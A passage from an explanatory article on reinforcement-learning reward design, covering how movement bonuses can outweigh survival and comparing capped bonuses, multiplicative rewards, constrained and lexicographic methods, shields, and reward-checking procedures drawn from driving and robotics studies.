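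In a stricter experiment, the researchers gave Haiku and two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a complete description of the interface and the list of faults before the first attempt. The effect of refinement ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Every reward function passed the interface checks, so the earlier misreadings had come from an incomplete description. A designer can get much of the benefit of refinement by documenting the interface fully and asking for bonuses that the agent can collect only once.

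The warnings can also do harm. In a small rerun with three seeds, removing the accumulation warning raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, apparently because the warning had prompted changes to reward functions that were already working. In two simulated running tasks, the warning went off every time because the tasks had no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always 0. In response, the model deleted useful parts of its reward. Anyone applying this method to survival would first have to define success, for example as lasting until the time limit, and measure it separately from the reward.

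### Limiting the damage and counting collisions

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses a model's judgement only to set the potential in potential-based shaping. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and picks the one it judges closer to the goal, and a second network turns these choices into a potential between 0 and 0.9. The potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, so wrong choices can slow learning but can't change the best policy. Because the potential is capped at 0.9, reaching the goal, which is worth 1, still earns a positive reward. An agent that died would lose reward on the fatal step, because the potential would drop from a positive value to 0. The tests used robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer, so they don't show how the method affects deaths.

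Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did measure safety in *DriveVLM-RL*, which compares rewards for a simulated car driving among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Two of the rewards came from Revolve, a system in which a language model writes reward code and improves it over many rounds with human feedback. During training, the researchers' own method uses a vision-language model to judge how dangerous a scene looks. The table gives averages over three training runs. An episode ends at the first collision.

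| Reward | Episodes with a collision | Distance per episode | Collisions per km, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 8% | 14 m | 130.8 |
| Revolve | 77% | 910 m | 1.18 |
| Revolve-auto | 93% | 1,284 m | 0.81 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 19% | 1,347 m | 1.61 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reward code written by a language model can't reliably produce safe driving. The collision rates support this, but Revolve-auto had the fewest collisions per kilometre of the methods tested. That result seems to depend on how they averaged the data. Dividing each method's collision rate by its average distance gives 0.72 collisions per kilometre for Revolve-auto and 0.14 for DriveVLM-RL, which reverses the order. The published figures may instead average the per-kilometre rate over episodes, which would give great weight to early crashes.

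People can write unsafe driving rewards too. One hand-written reward in the comparison penalised abrupt braking and steering, and led to collisions in 82% of episodes. The simplest hand-written reward, with a single penalty for collisions, had one of the lowest collision rates because the car hardly moved.

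## How can survival be ranked above every bonus?

A designer who wants both movement and safety has to reward movement without letting that reward outweigh survival. Methods range from limiting the bonuses, which only reduces the incentive to sacrifice survival for them, to using controllers that block fatal actions.

### Limiting the total bonus

The simplest method is to cap the total bonus below the return the agent loses by dying. In the Health Gathering example, dying lowers the agent's return by 199 at γ = 0.99, while a movement bonus of 3 per step can raise it by up to 300. If the bonus stops once the agent has collected 10 in an episode, running can never make up for certain death.

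A capped bonus can still outweigh a risk of death. If the cap is 10, an agent that could collect the full bonus at once would accept any chance of dying below 10/199, or about 5%. To make the agent refuse a 0.1% risk, the designer would have to set the cap below 0.2, which may be too small to guide learning.

Giving each bonus only once per episode also caps the total, and it stops the agent from gaining by repeating the same step in a loop. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combined this limit with a rule for subtracting bonuses. Its agents followed written instructions in a gridworld, such as putting a red ball next to a blue box. A classifier recognised when an agent had completed a simpler step, such as going to the red ball, and the agent received a bonus for each relevant step. If the agent completed the whole task, the method subtracted its bonuses on the last move,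 as in the curiosity method of Forbes and colleagues. If the agent failed, it kept them, because subtracting them would have given every failure a return of 0, and the bonuses might then have guided the agent less.

To make sure that a failure never earns more than a success, they limit the size of each bonus b:

b < γᴴr / n

Here H is the longest possible episode, r is the reward for succeeding on the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. In one of the paper's tasks, H is 128, n is 36 and r is 2, while an immediate success earns almost 20. Assuming γ = 0.99, each bonus would have to be below about 0.015. If the designer knew that a good agent needs at most 20 steps, the limit would rise to about 0.39.

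Mirchandani and colleagues tested the method in six environments, with three training runs in each. Agents learned faster in four. The gain was marginal in the environment with over 1.5 million possible instructions, and there was no gain where finding the simpler steps was about as hard as the task.

This limit applies to individual episodes and doesn't account for how likely each outcome is. Suppose success is worth 10. A careful route succeeds half the time and collects no bonuses when it fails, for an average return of 5. A riskier route succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise kills the agent after it has collected bonuses worth 1, for an average of 5.05. The agent prefers the riskier route, even though no single failure earns as much as a success.

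A designer who cares most about survival could reverse the rule and deduct an agent's bonuses only if it dies. In Health Gathering, an agent that runs at a 1% risk per step almost never survives all 2,100 steps, so running would be worth about 0, compared with 100 for staying safe. However, if the agent died after 300 steps, cancelling bonuses of 900 would take a deduction of about 5,800, because the deduction comes at the end and is discounted more than the bonuses. Reward clipping would remove most of that deduction. The rule would also deter smaller risks less, since an agent running at a 0.01% risk per step would survive 81% of episodes and keep its bonuses in those.

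Another option is to fade the bonus out by multiplying it by a weight that falls from 1 to 0 during training. In Health Gathering, running stops being the best policy once the weight falls below about two thirds, which reduces the bonus from 3 to less than 1.99. The method of Behboudian and colleagues, which gradually withdraws advice, uses the same idea. Fading protects only the final policy, since the agent may die many times while the bonus is large.

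### Multiplying instead of adding

With an added movement bonus, a robot that is scraping along a wall earns as much for its speed as one that is moving safely. Multiplying the bonus by a safety score reduces it when something has gone wrong. In the table below, the safety score is 1 for a robot that is upright and clear of obstacles and 0.1 for one that is touching a wall. The speed score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 2. (All the figures are invented.)

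| Behaviour | Safety | Speed | Added: safety + 2 × speed | Multiplied: safety × 2 × speed | Multiplied with a base: safety × (1 + 2 × speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Walk carefully | 1 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Charge along the wall | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

When the terms are added, charging earns the most, as it would at any weight above about 1.3. When they are multiplied, careful walking earns the most at any weight, because the weight scales both products equally. Charging would then earn more only if it were more than ten times as fast as walking.

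Simple multiplication works poorly for a robot that can't yet walk, because the robot earns nothing for standing and 0.2 for charging. The formula in the last column avoids this by adding a base reward inside the brackets, so the robot earns 1 for standing safely.

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, combines reward terms by both addition and multiplication. In its hurdle task, the reward is the product of a posture score, a speed score and a collision factor, which is 0.1 when the robot is touching an obstacle and 1 otherwise. In a task where the robot walks through a forest of thin poles, the reward is the average of the posture and speed scores, multiplied by a collision factor, so a robot that stands still can earn about half the maximum.

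The robots in the hurdle task learned to run but not to jump. Sferrazza and colleagues report that the robots found poses in which they could hit the hurdle and steady themselves without falling, which would have ended the episode. Under the multiplied reward, a robot touching the hurdle earns at most a tenth of the full reward. Jumping would have earned far more, but the robots never discovered it.

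Multiplying by a safety score also does nothing if the score stays at 1 until the agent dies. In Health Gathering, a running agent would collect its full bonus on every step before the fatal one, which ends the episode, so the break-even condition would not change. The score has to fall before the accident, for example as a robot starts to tip over or gets close to an edge. The posture score in *HumanoidBench* does this for falls, but for other dangers the designer needs a way to measure how close the agent is to an accident.

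### Ranking safety, target and comfort

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, used multiplication to rank several requirements. They sort them into three classes. For a self-driving car, safety means never hitting a wall, the target is to complete a lap, and comfort includes steering smoothly and keeping to the centre of the track. With one requirement in each class, the potential is

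Φ = S + S × T + S × T × C

where S, T and C are scores for safety, target and comfort. S is 1 while the car is safe and 0 after a crash, and the other two can take any value from 0 to 1. For a car halfway round the track with a comfort score of 0.8, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. Letting comfort drop to 0.4 costs the car 0.2, while hitting the wall costs it the whole 1.9.

The researchers compared this reward with several others. They trained ten agents with each reward and tested each agent in 50 episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent stayed safe, then the percentage in which it also reached the target. The walker is a two-legged robot crossing ground with holes and obstacles.

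| Reward | Driving | Lunar lander | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment's original reward | 74 / 74 | 98 / 72 | 84 / 29 |
| Scores added with equal weights | 99 / 69 | 91 / 91 | 7 / 3 |
| Scores added, more weight on safety | 96 / 75 | 94 / 91 | 6 / 3 |
| One logical formula for the whole task | 38 / 32 | 92 / 0 | 98 / 0 |
| Ranked potential | 97 / 73 | 91 / 91 | 85 / 85 |

The ranked potential did far better than the other rewards on the hardest task, but it was not the safest on any of the three tasks. The safest walkers never reached the end of the course. Giving safety more weight in a sum didn't help the walker, perhaps because the four comfort requirements, weighted 0.25 each, together counted as much as safety, which had a weight of 1.

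A later version, *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), tested the method on eight simulated tasks and on small real race cars, one of which completed a full lap. It reports good results with up to seven requirements, but calls handling larger numbers of conflicting requirements an open problem.

A more basic objection is that, by the invariance theorem, potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. That depends only on the original reward, which here is for reaching the target. A crash matters only because it ends the episode before the car gets there. Suppose a shortcut reaches the target 90% of the time and otherwise crashes, while a slower route reaches it 85% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. The shortcut is the better policy under the original reward, and it stays better even if the potential ranks safety first.

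If the designer doesn't reset the potential to 0 when an episode ends, a car that survives keeps its potential and a car that crashes loses it. This adds a real incentive to survive, but the invariance theorem no longer applies. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by two of the same researchers, takes a cleaner approach by keeping target and comfort in the potential and making safety a separate constraint.

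### A limit on the death rate

A constraint lets the designer state how much danger is acceptable instead of guessing the right penalty. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected cost at or below d. If dying has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected total cost of an episode is the probability of dying in it.

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a death penalty that changes during training. This penalty, λ, is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round of training, the algorithm updates it:

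new λ = λ + α × (measured death rate − d)

The step size α sets how fast the penalty changes, and λ never goes below 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit.

The table applies the update to Health Gathering, with the same movement bonus of 3 and 1% risk per step but no fixed death penalty. It uses a limit d of 10% and an α of 100, and assumes that the agent learns the best policy for the current penalty in each round. By the break-even formula, running is the best policy while the penalty is below 201. An agent that runs is almost certain to die over 2,100 steps.

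| Round | Death penalty | Best policy | Death rate | Change in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Run | 100% | +90 |
| 2 | 90 | Run | 100% | +90 |
| 3 | 180 | Run | 100% | +90 |
| 4 | 270 | Stay safe | 0% | −10 |

The penalty then falls by 10 per round until it reaches 200, when the agent starts running again and the penalty jumps to 290. From then on, the agent runs in one round out of every ten and stays safe in the other nine. Its average death rate is exactly 10%, but if training stops in a round when the agent runs, the designer gets an agent that dies in every episode.

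Real agents can usually choose policies of intermediate risk and change more gradually, but the same kind of oscillation still occurs. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) measured it in simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With an adjustable penalty, it roughly kept to the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its violations then rose sharply, because the penalty needed to restrain it had risen faster than the algorithm could adjust. Starting with a very high penalty of 1,000 prevented violations in two simpler tasks, but could substantially reduce the agent's return.

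Their own method, *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), recalculates the multiplier from scratch at every update and looks for a small change in policy that improves the return while keeping the cost within the limit. It brought costs close to the limit in every task and generally enforced the limit better than the adjustable penalty, without giving up return.

They also tried fixed penalties on the four-legged robot. With a penalty of 1, it accumulated very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. A designer could easily miss the right value, which is the main practical argument for specifying a limit instead.

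Achiam and colleagues also proved a bound on how far a CPO update can exceed the limit:

√(2δ) × γε/(1 − γ)²

Here δ limits the size of the update, and ε measures how much the new policy's actions change the expected cost in the worst state. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. A probability of death can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.0007. The practical version of CPO also relies on approximations, so the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments.

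Adjustable penalties are still widely used because they need only small changes to standard algorithms such as PPO, and recent work tries to make them more stable. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses feedback control to adjust the penalty for dying. The method estimates the disturbances that push costs away from the limit and corrects for them, which reduced oscillation in simulations. It has not yet been applied to real robots.

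A single penalty for the whole environment also cannot be high near a hazard and low elsewhere. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows this by using a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. According to the paper, such networks can make oscillation worse. They may also penalise safe ground beside a hazard, such as the gap in a line of lava, or forget a hazard once the agent stops visiting it. The paper's remedy is to add a term that responds to a violation immediately, before the multiplier adjusts.

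### What an average leaves open

A 10% limit on deaths gives an agent no incentive to die less often than that. In the Health Gathering example, the agent gets the highest return within the limit by running in one episode out of ten and dying in nearly all of those. A designer who wants as few deaths as possible has to guess the lowest achievable death rate. If the guess is too low, no policy can satisfy the limit, and an adjustable penalty will keep rising.

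An average death rate can also hide where the deaths occur. An agent that always dies on one map in twenty and never on the others meets a 5% limit. A separate limit for each map would prevent this, if the designer knows in advance which maps differ.

Limiting the average cost can also be a problem when the cost measures damage, which can be small or large. Suppose one policy causes damage of 1 in every episode, while another causes none in 99 episodes and 100 in the next. Both average 1 per episode. *BCPPO* (2026) and *SteinGate* (2026) argue that limiting the average is not enough here, because it can miss rare but severe damage.

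*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that the total cost exceeds some bound c. It estimates this probability from the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost, using Cantelli's inequality:

probability that cost ≥ c is at most σ² / (σ² + (c − μ)²)

For c = 10, this gives 0 for the steady policy and 99/(99 + 81), or 55%, for the erratic one, whose true figure is 1%. If the designer allows a 5% chance of exceeding the bound, the method rejects the erratic policy even though it meets the requirement. This caution may be welcome where safety matters most, but it can also rule out useful policies.

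If death is the only harm counted and always counts as 1, limiting the average harm already limits the probability of death. These methods are more useful when an agent can survive with different amounts of damage, or when one accident can kill many people.

### Strict priority

A *lexicographic* ordering works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that first maximise one reward, then use a second to choose among the policies that do equally well on the first. Unlike a constraint, a lexicographic ordering doesn't require the designer to know how safe an agent can be.

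One version learns two Q-values for each action, one for survival and one for the task. If entering the lava gives a survival reward of −1, then in the second square of the lava gridworld, moving right has a survival value of −1 and every other action has a survival value of 0. The agent discards moving right, however large the bonus for it, and chooses the remaining action with the highest task value, which is moving down.

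Learned values are never exact, so the agent must treat actions as equally safe if their survival values differ by less than some tolerance τ. The proof that the agent finds the best policy requires τ to be smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions, and the designer usually doesn't know that difference. For a larger τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss in the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ).

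This loss can be large even when τ is small. With τ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, it can reach 0.1 on a scale where death on the first step counts as 1. Suppose running adds a 0.05% risk of death per step. The agent treats running as no more dangerous than standing still, so it runs on every step for even the smallest bonus and survives for 2,000 steps on average.

An agent with strict priorities and very little tolerance for extra risk never moves if every movement is slightly riskier than standing still. Something like this may have happened in one of the safety tests, a large gridworld with unsafe squares where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time. The version based on Q-values was the safest of all the algorithms tested, but it earned no reward. Two other lexicographic versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as most of the competing methods, so strict priorities don't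 always keep an agent from moving.

Those two versions learn a policy directly. They improve the first objective until it settles, then use a Lagrange multiplier to hold it near that level while improving the second. The designer doesn't have to choose a limit, but the agent may remain at a poor level of safety if that is the best it has learned.

In one test, simulated cars at a busy junction were supposed to avoid collisions first and reach their destinations second. Every algorithm had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but the cars still got better at reaching their destinations. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. For a designer who ranks survival first, it is a serious failure, because the agent pursues the second objective without having achieved the first. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training.

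### Blocking fatal actions

A *shield* checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that it identifies as fatal. Rewards can't override it, however large they are. Unlike the lexicographic algorithms, it can also protect the agent during training.

In the lava gridworld, an untrained agent that moves at random reaches the goal before the lava in about one attempt in eleven. With a shield that leaves the agent in place whenever it tries to enter the lava, the same agent always reaches the goal, after 72 moves on average. The shortest safe route takes six moves, so the agent can still learn a shorter route without dying in the process.

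Achiam and colleagues describe a 2016 driving system with a similar division of labour. A neural network learns what the car should try to do, and a separate planner that isn't learned chooses the car's path and enforces the safety rules.

The main difficulty is knowing which actions are fatal. This is obvious in a gridworld, but Berducci and colleagues point out that earlier planners for self-driving cars, which enforce hard safety limits, assume perfect knowledge of how the environment behaves. A designer could instead train a model to predict danger, but it will make mistakes and may need examples of deaths to learn from.

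A shield also has to check far enough ahead. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 10 metres to stop. If the shield checks only the next tenth of a second, it will intervene only in the last metre before a wall, when the car can no longer stop in time. It has to block any action that would make a later failure unavoidable.

When outcomes are uncertain, a shield has to allow some risk. Suppose an agent has to cross a line of lava through a one-square gap, and 10% of its moves turn into a push in a random direction. Half of the pushes from the gap send it into the lava, so each move there has a 5% chance of killing it. A shield that allows no risk would keep the agent from reaching the goal. One that allows a 5% risk on any move would let the agent cross, but might also let it take the same risk repeatedly for a movement bonus. The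 designer could limit the total risk in an episode, but would again have to decide how much danger is acceptable and estimate it reliably.

Shielding alone doesn't teach the agent to avoid dangerous actions. An agent that has always been kept out of the lava has never learned that entering it is fatal, so it may walk in if the shield fails or the designer removes it. Adding a penalty for each blocked attempt would teach the agent to avoid those actions. The shield also doesn't stop an agent from circling for points, so the designer still needs a reward that favours finishing the task.

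## How can a designer check that survival really comes first?

A death penalty, a limit on the death rate and a shield all depend on numbers or predictions that may be wrong. A designer can find some of these mistakes before training by calculating the returns of a few imagined episodes. Others appear only in the behaviour of a trained agent.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) collected 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They examined ten in detail, writing to the papers' authors for missing details, and applied eight checks that also work for other tasks. Failing any of the first five reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing any of the last three is a warning sign.

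| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, with no argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined in detail gave such an argument |
| 2. Order of preference | A worse episode has a higher return | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse has a higher average return than playing safe | 9 of 9 |
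| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly in a way the reward encourages | One mild case |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward until the agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rules for ending an episode | 9 of 10 |

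For the shaping check, Knox and colleagues recommend that designers "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Arriving without a collision is an outcome, but a penalty for changing lanes prescribes a way of achieving it, and would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Identifying shaping takes some judgement, and two more of the 19 papers were borderline. A reward function can pass this check and still be dangerous, because harmless shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even if that policy is fatal.

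A designer can't find an outcome missing from a reward function by studying the terms already in it. Knox and colleagues compared each reward function with their own list of outcomes, which included collisions, fuel, passenger experience and obeying the law, and they concede that this was highly subjective. In a survival task, a reward that counts only deaths gives the agent no reason to avoid injuries it survives.

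When reward terms overlap, it is easy to misjudge the total weight of an outcome. For example, a collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car. The survey may have found no spectacular loopholes because designers working by trial and error would have noticed them and changed the reward. If the reward is not fully described, nobody else can repeat the survival arithmetic, which needs every item in the last row of the table.

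### Scoring a crash by hand

To check whether a reward function ranks outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues imagined two episodes. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second episode, so it should have the higher return.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the article's preprint, gives the calculations in an appendix. The table shows five of them, without discounting, along with the return for a successful trip.

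| Task and main rewards | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 1 per metre of progress, almost nothing for collision damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout: up to 5 per time step for speed, −10 for a collision | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway: up to 1 per time step for speed, −10 for a collision | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town: a bonus for distance from other cars, −50 for a collision, 100 for arriving | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
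| Intersection: −0.01 per time step, −10 for a collision, 1 for arriving | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

On the roundabout, the collision penalty cancels the reward for about a fifth of a second of driving. In the fourth row, the bonus for keeping away from other cars adds up to 225 over half the route, more than the collision penalty of 50. A bonus meant for safety can therefore outweigh the collision penalty, just as a bonus for speed can.

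These totals depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but in the first four rows the totals for crashing and parking are so far apart that modest changes to those assumptions wouldn't change which is higher. One of the seven reward functions that failed was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

The check covers only the episodes that the designer thinks of comparing. Knox and colleagues give a less obvious comparison. If the reward grows steadily with progress, a taxi that always stops halfway has the same average return as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

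### The indifference point

An agent rarely faces a choice between certain safety and a certain crash. More often, it can take a risk that usually turns out well. The three returns show how much risk the reward function tolerates. Let p be the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked have the same average return when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

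p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which success returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. The outcomes are in the right order, so this reward function passes the preference check. But p is 50/60, or about 83%, so driving has a higher average return than staying parked whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six, a limit few people would accept as passengers.

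The intersection reward in the table has almost the same indifference point, which depends on the time limit. A car that waits loses 0.01 per time step, or 1 over the 20-second limit. In a version of the task with obstructed views, the limit is 60 seconds, so waiting loses 3. If a successful crossing still takes 4 seconds, the tolerable crash risk rises from 17% to 35%, although the collision penalty hasn't changed.

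To compare these figures with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted them to kilometres per collision:

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

The fraction is the number of successful trips for each crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in the crash. Under the intersection reward, driving is only as good as staying parked if the car crashes once every 0.11 km. Under the most cautious reward function, for a car driving among pedestrians, the break-even rate is one crash every 1.02 km, which is 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk 16- to 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

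The comparison with people is rough. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and the estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies a general crash rate by 37. The simulated trips are only 20 to 40 metres long and cover difficult stretches of road. If a car met one such intersection per kilometre and drove safely in between, the intersection reward would break even at about one collision every 6 km. A drunk teenager would still be hundreds of times safer, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

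The calculation treats every crash as equally bad and covers only three outcomes. The designer still has to decide what risk is acceptable. If the agent faces the same risk on every step, the designer can instead use the break-even formula from earlier, which accounts for discounting.

### Do beginners need lenient penalties?

Lowering the crash risk an agent will accept to a sensible level takes a very large penalty. If a successful trip earns 10 and staying parked earns 0, the crash penalty has to be 99,990 for driving to break even at one crash in 10,000 trips. An untrained agent that crashes on half its trips would then average about -50,000 per trip. It would learn to stay parked and get no driving practice, much like the Walker2D figure that stood still. Some designers might therefore choose a more lenient penalty.

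Knox and colleagues accept that a learner can get stuck in this way, but they reject a permanently lenient penalty as the solution. The penalty a learner can cope with depends on how well it drives, so one that suits a beginner will be too small once the agent improves. They suggest starting from a better policy, or with a small penalty that gradually rises to its full value. The true reward would contain the full penalty throughout, and the temporary reduction would count as shaping.

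They didn't test this schedule. It gives the agent a reason to accept crashes early in training, which may be tolerable in a simulator but not on a road. If the car still crashes once in 1,000 trips when the penalty reaches its full value, it will stop driving. That would be the right result for a designer who accepts at most one crash in 10,000 trips.

### Comparing many episodes

Muslimani and colleagues turned the preference check into a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks a set of episodes, and a program checks each pair against the ranking by return. If there are no ties, the score is

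(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

so 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the score, provided all the episodes start from the same state or the same mix of states.

The driving example adds a fourth prospect, a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash, with an average return of 4. A person would probably rank it below staying parked, but its return is higher. The person's ranking and the returns agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That score looks respectable even though the one misordered pair determines whether the car accepts a 10% risk of crashing. A designer who cares about survival should therefore check every pair that involves a death separately.

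The score can still help people choose between reward functions. In Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld from the study of expert designers, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. Scores based on 12 episodes agreed closely with scores based on 1,200. However, the episodes have to show varied behaviour, because the score can't reveal errors in situations that the episodes don't include.

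Evidence from a harder task is less certain. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five members, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. Practitioners in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average.

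Some systems automate the comparison. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes one for a racing game, in which a language model writes many reward functions. The system scores them against stored preferences and trains agents only on the highest-scoring ones.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need recorded episodes. The method constructs hypothetical pairs of outcomes, such as fewer critical cases under a strict lockdown and more under a looser one, and sets the reward weights from preferences between them. The resulting rewards matched the true ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. A designer could use the same approach to ask how much speed is worth a given risk of death, without needing examples of actual deaths. However, the tests took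 preferences from a known reward function or a language model, so they don't show how reliably people would answer such questions.

### Checking the training software

A reward function can pass all these checks as written and still be changed before it reaches the agent. Knox warns about clipping in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, and staying parked is worth 0, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when the risk of a crash is 50%.

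Knox also recommends calculating how far ahead the discount factor γ lets the agent look. A reward shrinks to a tenth of its value after log(0.1)/log(γ) steps, which is about 229 steps at γ = 0.99. For a car that makes ten decisions per second, that is 23 seconds. At γ = 0.9, it is only 2.2 seconds, so a crash several seconds after the mistake that caused it has little influence on what the car learns.

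Very small test environments can reveal other faults in the software. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) provides a set of them for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. Two of these, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, test for a bias towards prolonging or ending episodes. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns 1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should end the episode at once.

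Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, an imitation method that uses the kind of discriminator described earlier. Two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. The third succeeded in EarlyTerm− but failed in EarlyTerm+. A designer who ran only one of the tests would have missed the bias in at least one implementation.

The same two tests are useful with a hand-written reward. For example, if the training code adds 2 to every reward, the agent will prolong episodes in EarlyTerm− when it should end them. Another *DERAIL* environment, RiskyPath, offers a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or to a reward of −100. It catches algorithms that treat a lucky outcome as one the agent can control. These environments test only the learning algorithm and its software, so they can't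 show whether the reward for the designer's own task is right.

### Measuring survival separately

Once an agent has trained on the real task, the designer should report its true return, its shaped return and its survival rate separately. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers that used shaping, and none separated the shaping reward from the true one. Most compared agents on other measures, such as collisions, without reporting returns, so readers couldn't tell whether a car crashed because crashing earned more reward or because the car had learned badly.

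Plotting the shaped and true returns during training can help distinguish an agent that is chasing the bonus from one that hasn't learned the task. In the Health Gathering example with a movement bonus of 3 and γ = 0.99, an agent that switches from staying safe to running raises its shaped return from 100 to 151, while its true return, which leaves out the bonus, falls from 100 to 0. If both returns stay low, the agent probably hasn't learned the task. But if the death penalty in the true reward is too small, both returns can rise while the agent dies more often, so the designer also needs to count deaths.

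A designer can evaluate the agent with a score that leaves out the shaping rewards, as the medikit experiment in *ViZDoom* did. That score subtracted 100 for a death. An idle agent scored 284, and the maximum was 2,100. After a million training steps, the agent averaged about 1,300, so it had clearly learned to live longer and not just to collect medikits.

An average score of 1,300 could come from an agent that always dies after 1,400 tics, or from one that survives the full time in 56% of episodes and does no better than an idle agent in the rest. The training curves suggest something closer to the second case, because the agent sometimes got a perfect score but from some starting positions seemed to live no longer than a random player. Reporting the share of episodes that ended in death would have distinguished the two cases.

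A designer can also record how each episode ended, to separate deaths from timeouts. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava experiments, the unshaped agents shifted between the two, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The designer can set an automatic warning for high reward with low success, as in the work on rewards written by language models.

A designer can break the return down by term to see where the reward comes from, but a large term may have little influence on behaviour, as with the *HuMBLE* robots' survival bonus. Comparing a safe episode with a fatal one, term by term, is more informative because it shows which terms favour the fatal one.

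### Changing one bonus at a time

To find out whether a bonus causes deaths, the designer can train agents with and without it and compare how often they die. Varying the size of the bonus, as Reda and colleagues did with Walker2D's alive bonus, shows how close the current value is to a dangerous one. Several runs are essential, because a single run may fail for unrelated reasons.

If two reward terms encourage the same behaviour, removing only one may not change what the agent does, and the designer could wrongly conclude that both are harmless. Removing both at once would reveal the problem. A designer can also remove a bonus that the agent needs to learn, and mistake the resulting failure for evidence that the bonus was safe.

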